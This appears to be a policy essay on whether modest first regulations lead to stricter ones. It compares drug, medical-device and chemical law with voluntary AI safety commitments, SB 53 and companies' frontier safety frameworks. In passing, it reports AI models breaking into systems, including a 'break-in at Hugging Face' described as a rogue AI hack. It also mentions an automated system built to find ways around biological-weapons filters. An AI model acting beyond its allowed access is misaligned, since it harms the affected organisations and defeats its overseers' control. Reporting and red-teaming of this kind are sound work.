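Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices, and his bill was in trouble. After newspapers reported Kelsey's role in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill within three months. The law left out his price controls, but companies now had to wait for the FDA's explicit approval and show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

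Congress also applied the new standard to drugs that the FDA had let onto the market since 1938. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels of specialists, who examined thousands of products and their makers' claims. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in the review effective and 1,051 (nearly a third) ineffective, and had not finished reviewing the other 167.

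The review was slow. Companies fought individual decisions up to the Supreme Court, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the FDA to keep to a timetable. Congress also exempted many drugs from before 1938, and some stayed on sale for decades without approval. But most of the market eventually came under the stricter rule.

Stricter approval also had drawbacks. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year by more than half. Other researchers objected that the number had started to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too. Defenders of light rules for AI fairly point out that the delays caused by a strict regime attract less attention than the disasters caused by a weak one.

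Drug law supports gradualism less strongly than the ozone treaty does. Congress acted only after disasters, and more than twenty years passed between its major reforms. The weak laws did help, however. The 1906 law created a body of inspectors and chemists who tracked down nearly all of Massengill's unsold elixir, and the 1938 law gave Kelsey and her colleagues experience in judging evidence of safety. By 1962 legislators could give approval powers to an agency that had just prevented harm by delaying a drug. The 1938 law had also made companies responsible for producing the evidence, so Congress had to raise the standard but not shift the burden of proof.

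### Medical devices and the 510(k) route

The 1938 law also covered medical devices, but it required no review of them before sale. In the 1960s the FDA brought a few devices under its stricter rules for drugs by persuading courts that they were legally drugs. Then the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device launched in late 1970, injured many users, and by 1975 the agency had received reports of at least 16 deaths. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976.

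On paper this was not a weak law. It sorted devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, had to meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, would also have to meet performance standards written by the FDA. Class III devices, such as heart valves, needed premarket approval, which required the company to show that the device was reasonably safe and effective. Any new type of device would automatically go into Class III unless the FDA reclassified it.

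The weakness came from how the law treated devices already on sale. Congress let them stay on the market while the FDA classified them, but worried that this would give their makers an unfair advantage over new competitors. It therefore allowed a company to sell a new device under the same rules as an older one if the new device was "substantially equivalent" to one on sale before the law. The company only had to notify the FDA 90 days in advance, under section 510(k) of the amended statute. In *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer who represents device companies, writes that Congress expected this route to have a "minor and transitory role".

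Section 510(k) became the main route to market instead, because the rest of the plan did not work. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014) describes how the FDA took 14 years to classify the existing types of device and wrote very few of the performance standards. Premarket approval required far more work from companies and officials than a notification, so both had reasons to prefer section 510(k). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* reports that in the first ten years, more than 80 percent of new Class III devices entered the market through section 510(k), although Class III devices were supposed to need full approval.

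The FDA also let a company compare its device with one that had come through the 510(k) route. A device from 1988 could rely on one from 1983, which relied on one from 1975. According to the Institute of Medicine, by 1989 the FDA feared that a court would reject this practice and push many new devices into full approval. The agency asked Congress to endorse the practice, and Congress did so in a 1990 law. The law also required the FDA to finish moving the remaining high-risk devices to full approval or into a lower class. By 2009, the FDA had still not done this for 26 of the more than 170 such types of device.

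The company chooses the older device, known as a predicate, and can choose a poor one. A device that its maker has withdrawn can still be a predicate unless the FDA has banned it or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. The FDA estimated that 29 percent of cleared devices either had never gone on sale or were no longer available, and companies could still use them as predicates.

The ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, had a metal ball that moved inside a metal socket. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), the FDA cleared it in 2008 because each of its main features resembled something in an earlier device, although no earlier device had combined them. In the New England Journal of Medicine, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry through 95 devices to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar,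 the Ring and the Sivash. No regulator had assessed the safety of those three hips, and surgeons had long since stopped using them because so many patients needed a second operation.

DePuy recalled its ASR hip after the same problem appeared. Metal-on-metal hips of this kind needed repair at least four times as often as traditional ones, according to UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). Australia's national register of joint replacements showed the ASR's high failure rate within nine months. A clinical trial might have found it before the hip went on sale, but the company did not have to run one.

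Surgical meshes show the same pattern as hips. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the predicates of the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 as far back as the records allowed. Almost all the devices in this family tree descended from six meshes sold before 1976. One of the six, Mersilene, had 183 descendants. Twelve of the 77 meshes had an ancestor that its maker had recalled for a serious flaw in its design or materials.

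When regulators clear a device because it resembles an older one, they can also miss a change in how it will be used. Mersilene was a mesh for repairing hernias, and nobody had tested it in the pelvic floor. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* explains that it served as the predicate for ProteGen, a sling for pelvic surgery, and that ProteGen became the "grandfather" of later pelvic meshes. ProteGen's maker recalled it in 1999. The FDA moved transvaginal mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into Class III only in 2016, after years of injuries and lawsuits. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling these products because they had not shown that the products were safe and effective enough.

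These cases show that the route can fail, but not how often. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers 2008 to 2017, found that devices with full approval had a 32.0 percent chance of recall within nine years, compared with 12.6 percent for devices that used the 510(k) route. This is only weak evidence that the lighter review is safer, because devices with full approval are riskier to begin with. Comparing 510(k) devices with each other is more useful. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* describes research that found these devices were more likely to be recalled later if their predicates had also been recalled.

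### Why the 510(k) route survived its critics

In September 2009 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. The Institute's committee reported in July 2011 that the route "cannot be transformed into a premarket evaluation of safety and effectiveness" as long as it relied on equivalence to any earlier device. The Institute recommended that the FDA gather the information needed for a new system and that Congress then replace the old one.

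The FDA rejected the main recommendation on the day the report came out. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said the agency did not think the 510(k) process "should be eliminated", though he was open to improvements. AdvaMed, the industry's trade association, also rejected the report, according to California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*. The Institute's advice was not binding, and a new system would probably have needed a new law.

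Congress was unlikely to pass such a law. McCarty (2011), in *IOM's proposal to scrap the 510(k) is kaput*, described senior Democrats as well as Republicans complaining to the FDA about its treatment of device companies. The FDA's device centre was also short of money. Since 2002, companies had paid fees towards the review of their products. Congress has to renew these fees every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate the terms. McCarty thought the prospect of cuts in public funding had made the centre more dependent on the fees and strengthened the companies' position. He predicted that nobody would still be talking about the IOM report in five years.

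The committee's own caution made rejection easier. It said that it did not believe unsafe devices were causing a public health crisis, and that nobody yet had enough information to design a replacement. In Kingdon's terms, the metal hips had created a recognised problem, but politicians had no finished proposal to adopt.

Shapiro argues that the route lasted because it is a good rule. In the 2013 fiscal year the FDA cleared 2,895 devices through it and gave full approval to 44 others. If all of them had needed full approval, the agency would have had to grant about 67 times as many, often for products that differed only slightly from ones doctors already knew. He also notes that the 1990 law lets the FDA demand clinical data when it needs them. In his view officials rescued an unworkable statute, and the device industry might not have survived if they had enforced it as written.

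He is persuasive about Congress's original plan, which asked too much of the FDA, and about minor changes to familiar devices. But a regulator could keep a quick route for such changes and still refuse to accept failed predicates or new combinations of old parts in high-risk implants. The delay over Class III devices is the clearest sign of lock-in, because Congress chose the better rule in 1976 and reaffirmed it in 1990, yet the FDA did not require full approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

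The 510(k) route is still in place for most devices. *FDA 510(k) Clearances* counts 3,195 devices that the FDA cleared through it in 2025. In 2023 the agency drafted advice on how companies should choose predicates, but stated that the advice did not change the legal standard. Even this advice was still on the "under construction" list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

The next fee agreement focuses on speed. FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft the agency negotiated with the industry in 2026, would cut the target for the average 510(k) decision from 128 days to 112. The final version is due in Congress by 15 January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The National Center for Health Research, a patient advocacy group, complains in its *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments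 (MDUFA) VI* that the draft places more than 200 requirements on the FDA and mentions safety only a handful of times. Device law therefore comes up for revision regularly, but companies help set the agenda and have mostly asked for faster decisions.

The 1976 law made a stricter regime harder to reach. Its exemption for old devices led to an exemption for new devices that resembled them, and thousands of companies then planned their products around the second exemption. Each device the FDA cleared could also serve as a predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared, so a device cleared by mistake could become the standard for later ones.

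### Industrial chemicals

President Gerald Ford signed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976, less than five months after the device law. It gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over most industrial chemicals. About 62,000 chemicals were already in use, and the law let companies keep making and selling them without showing that they were safe. The main exception was PCBs, a group of insulating fluids that Congress itself decided to phase out.

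A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, and could go ahead if the EPA did nothing in that time. The 1938 law set a similar 60-day wait for new drugs, but a chemical company, unlike a drug company, did not have to test its product first, and most notifications contained no data on health effects.

To order tests of whether a chemical was dangerous, the EPA generally had to show first that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it. Over about three decades, the agency required testing for roughly 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. The exemption also favored old chemicals over new ones, because a company that invented a safer substitute had to notify the EPA and risk restrictions, while its competitor could keep selling the older product.

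The EPA's powers to restrict a chemical turned out to be even harder to use. The agency spent ten years preparing a rule against asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer, and published it in 1989. The rule would have banned nearly all remaining asbestos products over seven years. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

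The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. But the statute required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of reducing an unreasonable risk, and the court read this as a duty to consider milder measures, such as warning labels, before a ban. It also thought that banning some products would cost far too much for each life saved. Having failed to ban asbestos after ten years of work and a 45,000-page record, the agency had little hope of banning anything less notorious. It completed no other ban on an existing chemical under that part of the law until Congress rewrote it in 2016.

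In June 2016 Congress passed the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act by large majorities from both parties. It removed the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to judge whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering costs, though the agency still weighs costs when it chooses a restriction. The EPA can now order tests more easily. It must also decide whether a new chemical is safe enough before it enters the market, and review existing chemicals, starting with the most worrying.

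Chemical companies had come to support reform. The European Union's much stricter 2006 law, REACH, required companies to supply safety data on their chemicals, including old ones, to keep selling them, so companies that sold in Europe had to collect much of the data anyway. American states had also begun to ban particular chemicals, and retailers had begun to refuse them, so manufacturers faced different rules in different places. In return for a stronger federal law, they obtained limits on what states could do. Members of Congress have been trying to strike a similar bargain over AI.

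The reform could not quickly make up for forty years of exemption. The 2016 law requires the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority chemicals under evaluation at a time, and each evaluation takes about three years. About 40,000 chemicals are in active use, so at this minimum rate the EPA would need around 6,000 years to evaluate them all. Many do not need a full evaluation, but officials have to decide which ones do. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to stop using it.

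The weak law clearly delayed a stronger one. It left tens of thousands of products on the market, backed by companies that would lose from a review, and it produced so little information that critics had trouble showing what was wrong. The later reform built on the old statute and agency, but most of the pressure for it came from Europe and the states.

### What differed between the four

| | Ozone treaty | Drugs | Medical devices | Chemicals |
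|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing products** | Included from the start | Products introduced from 1938 to 1962 reviewed; many older ones exempt | Stayed on sale and became the standard for new ones | About 62,000 exempt until 2016 |
| **Who had to prove what** | Nobody had to prove each use harmful; governments had to meet fixed limits | Companies had to show safety from 1938 and effectiveness from 1962 | Companies had to show that a device resembled an earlier one | The EPA had to show unreasonable risk |
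| **Built-in power to tighten** | Yes, and governments used it within three years | Little; Congress had to pass new laws | Yes, by moving devices to Class III, but the process was slow | Yes, but the 1991 ruling made it nearly unusable |
| **Did regulated firms gain from stricter rules?** | Yes, those with substitutes to sell | Partly, because approval kept out untested rivals | Mostly not | Not until state and European rules multiplied |
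| **Effect of the modest start** | Made reform easier | Helped a little, but Congress acted after disasters | Made reform harder | Made reform harder |

Four cases chosen because their outcomes are well known cannot establish a general rule. Suppose someone compares two successes and two failures on ten factors unrelated to the outcome, each as likely to be present as absent in any case. There is about a 74 percent chance that at least one factor will perfectly separate the successes from the failures. The two laws that lasted also came from the same Congress in the same year, so they may have shared a cause that the table omits, such as the turn against regulation in American politics soon afterwards.

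These cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for proving one. Disasters are not enough to produce a strong regime, since metal hips and pelvic mesh injured many people but led to stricter rules only for those products. A legal power to tighten the rules is not enough either. The FDA and the EPA both had one, but using it meant long proceedings against companies that wanted to keep selling. Nor is that power strictly necessary, because drug law became strict with little such power, though only after two disasters.

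The most plausible difference is who has to produce the evidence. The American laws on drugs, devices and chemicals all began with much the same procedure, in which a company notified an agency and could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. Only drug companies had to send evidence that the product itself was safe. Kelsey could therefore find that evidence inadequate, and a company lost time when its evidence was poor. When the EPA lacked evidence about a chemical, the company could keep selling it.

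California's SB 53 is closer to the chemicals law in this respect, because developers do not have to show anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. Gradualists can cite the ozone treaty as proof that a modest first law may lead quickly to a strict one, but amending SB 53 to require developers to show safety before release would change the kind of rule as well as its strength.

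## Whether voluntary safety commitments lead to binding ones

The main duty in SB 53, to publish a safety framework and follow it, began as a voluntary practice at a few companies. Gradualists hope that more practices will become law this way. Critics think companies make voluntary commitments to avoid regulation.

If voluntary commitments are a trial run for law, we would expect companies to keep most of them and make them more precise with experience, and legislators to copy them and then ask for more. If they are a substitute for law, we would expect companies to keep the easy ones, neglect the demanding ones, and loosen a commitment when it is about to restrict them. We would then expect legislators to pass nothing, or to require only what companies have already volunteered.

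A voluntary commitment that prevents a law can still leave the public better off. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, describes companies that volunteer just enough that campaigning for a law is no longer worth the effort. Suppose, with invented figures, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigners would have to spend 3 to get it. If companies volunteer measures worth 8, the law would add only 2, so campaigners don't act. The public gets 8, compared with 7 after a successful campaign. But if the companies later cut their measures back to 2, the public is worse off until campaigners can organise again.

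Maxwell and colleagues also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups. Companies apparently do more voluntarily when they fear regulation.

### Chemicals, nuclear power and investment banks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that every member company had to join. Members promised to follow codes of practice for work such as preventing pollution and transporting chemicals safely. They reported on their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

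Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using emissions data from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated what a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, so that they could compare each firm with similar ones. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

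Members of Responsible Care may have differed from other firms in unmeasured ways, and neither study tested whether the program delayed new laws. But King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 law required plants to report their emissions. Without that requirement, outsiders would have had little besides the members' own reports.

Nuclear power provides the strongest evidence for voluntary oversight. In 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. At an annual meeting, chief executives learned how their plants compared with everyone else's. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s, although government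 regulation also became stricter in those years.

Joseph Rees called his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because utilities believed that one more serious accident could end the whole industry. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute to the damages from a large accident at any reactor, and a 1988 amendment set the limit at $63 million for each reactor it owned. The industry's mutual insurer required INPO membership. Since most utilities had a regional monopoly, they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor.

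Even so, peer pressure sometimes worked only after the government stepped in. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

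AI developers share a reputation to some extent, since the summer break-ins by two companies' models led to calls for rules on every developer. But they have no mutual insurance, they compete hard for the same customers, and in the United States they have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is therefore weak evidence that the signatories of the White House Accord will police each other.

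The voluntary supervision of US investment banks ended badly. The European Union had told foreign financial groups that they would face restrictions unless a regulator in their home country supervised the whole group. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered to do this for the big investment banks, and let those that joined use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The five largest all joined. By late September 2008 Lehman Brothers had failed, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had sold themselves to commercial banks, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme, saying it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work".

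Cox blamed the banks' freedom to leave, but none had left. The SEC's inspector general found that officials had seen warning signs at Bear Stearns, including its heavy exposure to mortgages, and had not made it reduce the risk. Banks under compulsory supervision also failed in 2008. A regulator that depends on consent may be reluctant to press hard, but a binding programme with equally passive officials would probably not have saved Bear Stearns.

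### How well AI companies have kept their commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

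The average score was 53 percent, and the companies ranged from OpenAI at 83 percent to Apple, which joined a year after the first group, at 13 percent. The strongest area was marking AI-generated audio and images, at 92 percent, but many companies earned full marks there only because they made no such models. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, at 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The main text of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but this is too high to fit with eleven zeros and no full marks.)

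These scores measure disclosure, and a company may have good security that it prefers not to describe. The study also has no figures from before the companies signed, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those in the second. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better, which would mean that companies partly promised what they were already doing.

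The safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, but by less than one might expect. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve of them for the non-profit SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Six other companies had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not.

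Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores are natural in a young field. They rated only the text, so a company with careful staff but a vague document would score badly. They point out that a company could score 54 percent just by copying its competitors' best existing provision on each criterion. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not adopting commitments that competitors have already made.

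### How companies have revised their frameworks

The ratings describe the frameworks at one moment, but companies keep rewriting their frameworks. In this table, the xAI and Google DeepMind entries come from Stelling and colleagues, and the Anthropic entries come from the company's change log and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

| Company and date | Earlier text | Later text |
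|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | It leaves out all sophisticated insiders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside experts would test safeguards | The company "may" show outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One AI research threshold gave an example figure, twice the 2020–2024 rate of progress | Progress "substantially" faster than historical rates |
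| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No mention of competitors' risks in deployment decisions | The company may consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause |

Two of these companies loosened their commitments at about the time the commitments would have begun to restrict them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the month it first applied the standard to a model. xAI's draft framework contained numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published the next month, had no such thresholds. Either company may have had good technical reasons, but critics of voluntary commitments predict this pattern.

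Anthropic's 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy matters most because the original, from September 2023, was the first document of this kind. The original required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a danger threshold before the matching safeguards were ready.

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it said the policy had made it build better filters against weapons-related requests, which it put into use in May 2025 at reasonable expense. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require them. Anthropic was assessing its own policy, but the other companies' frameworks and the laws are public, so readers can check them.

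The thresholds had been less useful. Anthropic had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and competitors to act. Its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The federal government had done little. Some protections planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were beyond what any single company could provide.

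Anthropic therefore divided the policy into what it will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

As Williams and Freund explain, the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. But the default used to be strong future safeguards, whereas Anthropic now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think an honest statement is better than a promise the company would not keep. They also worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks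 without publishing anything in return.

Critics were harsher in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a debate on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him the policy was binding, and that a company that can change its policy at any time has not committed to anything. A defender replied that the strategy had always depended on such policies turning into regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely.

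The same critic thought the policies had also diverted safety advocates. By his rough estimate, 60 percent of the field's talent and money went into testing models and designing conditional commitments, when advocates could have been asking governments to slow AI down. A supporter of the rewrite answered that politicians had shown even less interest in slowing AI down than in conditional rules. Neither could prove what would have happened otherwise, but commitments can weaken the demand for law by diverting the people who would push for it, even if no legislator is deceived.

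Non-binding goals can produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, ahead of the January 2027 target it had set itself. Anthropic also wrote the test and judged the result. The test was whether the system found more than the outside hackers whom Anthropic pays for such discoveries.

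A commitment to pause is the most demanding promise in a safety framework. In July 2026, a panel reviewing companies for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified levels of danger, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

### The Race to the Top

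Anthropic's chief executive has long argued that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and others copy it because they want the same employees, customers and press coverage. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

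The main objection is that a company must build frontier models to have this influence, and building them makes everyone else move faster. Amodei accepts that there is a tension, since he thinks the Race to the Top works best for the company in the lead, which also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

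These effects are hard to weigh because nobody can observe an AI industry without Anthropic. The spread of practices is easier to check. The practice of publishing a framework spread from one company to twelve in about two years, which supports Amodei's argument. However, companies do not regularly copy one another's best provisions, or the twelve frameworks would score far higher. Only Anthropic had a senior executive clearly responsible for carrying out its framework. Recruits and journalists can easily see whether a company has a framework, but few will compare frameworks on 65 criteria.

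The same pressures can lower standards. If a company judges its own risk by how much it adds to what competitors already do, one company's weaker safeguards make everyone else's look adequate. Anthropic's new policy works against this by committing the company to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if it can do so at similar expense.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to work on security. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may therefore punish caution less than executives fear, though six weeks is a short delay and share prices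 move for many reasons. Whether OpenAI, Google or xAI now delays a model too will be a better test of the Race to the Top.

### When a law enforces a company's own promises

SB 53 lets California fine a company that breaks its own framework, which makes a promise more reliable but also riskier to write down. Suppose a company intends to have outsiders test every model before release, but expects that a tight schedule will prevent this about once in ten releases. If its framework says that outsiders "will" test every model, the company breaks the law on that one release and could face a fine of up to $1 million. A careful lawyer will recommend writing "may" instead, because the company can then carry out the same tests with no legal risk.

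The law's first year offers some evidence of this. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues rated Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead because they found it more comprehensive. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* says that it "may serve some regulatory requirements" but that Anthropic did not design it to be comprehensive. A company with two documents can make its more ambitious promises in the one that the state is less likely to enforce. However, Anthropic may simply have wanted one document that follows the statute's list of topics, and nothing it has published gives legal risk as the reason.

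The changes at xAI and Google DeepMind are also inconclusive. Both companies loosened the wording of their frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53, so they could at most have been preparing for it. A vague framework also doesn't protect a company completely, since the law lists subjects that the framework must address. But Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation, and a prosecutor would have very little basis for showing that a company broke a commitment qualified by a phrase such as "as appropriate".

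The EU's Code reduces the problem by requiring signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, whereas American law accepts almost any description. But even precise requirements can fail if the company judges its own compliance. Barkett and colleagues compare AI frameworks with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis, and the regulator's managers overruled their own engineers' objections. This happened even though the legal requirements were detailed and the regulator could have refused to certify the aircraft.

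GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's approach depends on officials checking what companies tell them. The legislature based SB 53 on the companies' existing practice, and the law's first large test was disappointing. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, one of the year's most important incidents, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, now thinks it was a mistake to settle for a narrower one than SB 1047.

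### When promises have become law

Binding AI rules have followed voluntary commitments, so the strongest claim against such commitments, that they prevent laws altogether, is false here. In October 2023, three months after the first companies made commitments to the White House, President Biden issued an executive order requiring reports of safety tests. The EU Code and the laws of California and New York all require safety frameworks, and Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The weaker claim, that legislators require little more than companies have already volunteered to do, fits the American state laws well and the EU less well.

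A binding rule may also be less durable than a voluntary commitment. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

Nuclear power has a clearer example of a voluntary practice first delaying a rule and then supplying its content. After Three Mile Island, INPO began to accredit utilities' training programmes. Congress told the NRC to set training requirements in an act signed in January 1983, but in 1985 the commission decided to rely on INPO's accreditation instead of writing a binding rule. The campaign group Public Citizen sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court decided that Congress had meant the requirements to be mandatory, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993. Utilities could easily follow it because their accredited programmes already met it.

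In that case and in the laws on AI frameworks, three conditions held before a voluntary practice became binding:

- Large companies already followed the practice, so a law would add little to their expenses and would make their competitors follow it too.
- Outsiders could tell whether a company was following it. Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but hardly anyone outside a company can see how well it guards its model weights.
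- Someone with legal power had a reason to act even though the voluntary version existed. For nuclear training this was a court enforcing an earlier statute, and in California it was a legislator who had already tried to pass a stricter bill.

Commitments to pause meet none of these conditions fully. They could be very expensive, outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has reached the threshold, and no legislature has made them binding. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company is likely to withdraw such a promise if no law follows soon. Legislators who want to make a costly promise binding therefore have to act while companies still say they accept it.

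Some legislators already treat voluntary measures as a stopgap. In their joint statement of September 2026, published by the New York State Assembly, the sponsors of the state laws asked developers to negotiate a common framework for pacing AI development that independent third parties could verify. They made the request because they expected AI to advance faster than they could legislate, but they did not regard the framework as a replacement for action by states, the federal government or other countries.

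## Reforming in steps or all at once when AI moves quickly

Legislators who want to make companies' more expensive promises binding can write one large law or several smaller ones. Economists argued over a similar choice in the 1990s, when the formerly communist countries of Eastern Europe were building market economies. Some wanted a "big bang", in which a government freed prices, opened trade and sold state firms at about the same time, while others wanted the same reforms in sequence. The models economists developed in those years explain which reforms voters will accept and keep. In these models, small steps are the better choice only under certain conditions.

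### Why a majority may reject a reform it would later defend

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that voters can reject a reform that would leave most of them better off. Suppose that 40 out of 100 voters know they will gain 1. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which. Each of the 60 therefore has an expected loss of a third, so they all vote no and the reform fails 60 to 40. If it had passed, 60 voters would have gained and 40 would have lost, and a majority would have voted to keep it.

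These voters are rational, don't mind risk and know the reform's overall effects. They can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that hurts most of them, but then they find out and can repeal it. They learn nothing from a reform they never tried, so uncertainty tends to protect existing arrangements. Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. In South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's firmest defenders.

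In a 2004 comment on *Resistance to Reform*, Ciccone objected that people adapt to a reform once it passes. Workers move into the industries it favours and, after going to the trouble of moving, want the reform to stay. Voters may therefore keep a reform that they would have rejected if they had known from the start how it would affect them. An AI developer that has built a testing department to comply with an unwelcome law might similarly come to defend the law, whether or not it is a good one.

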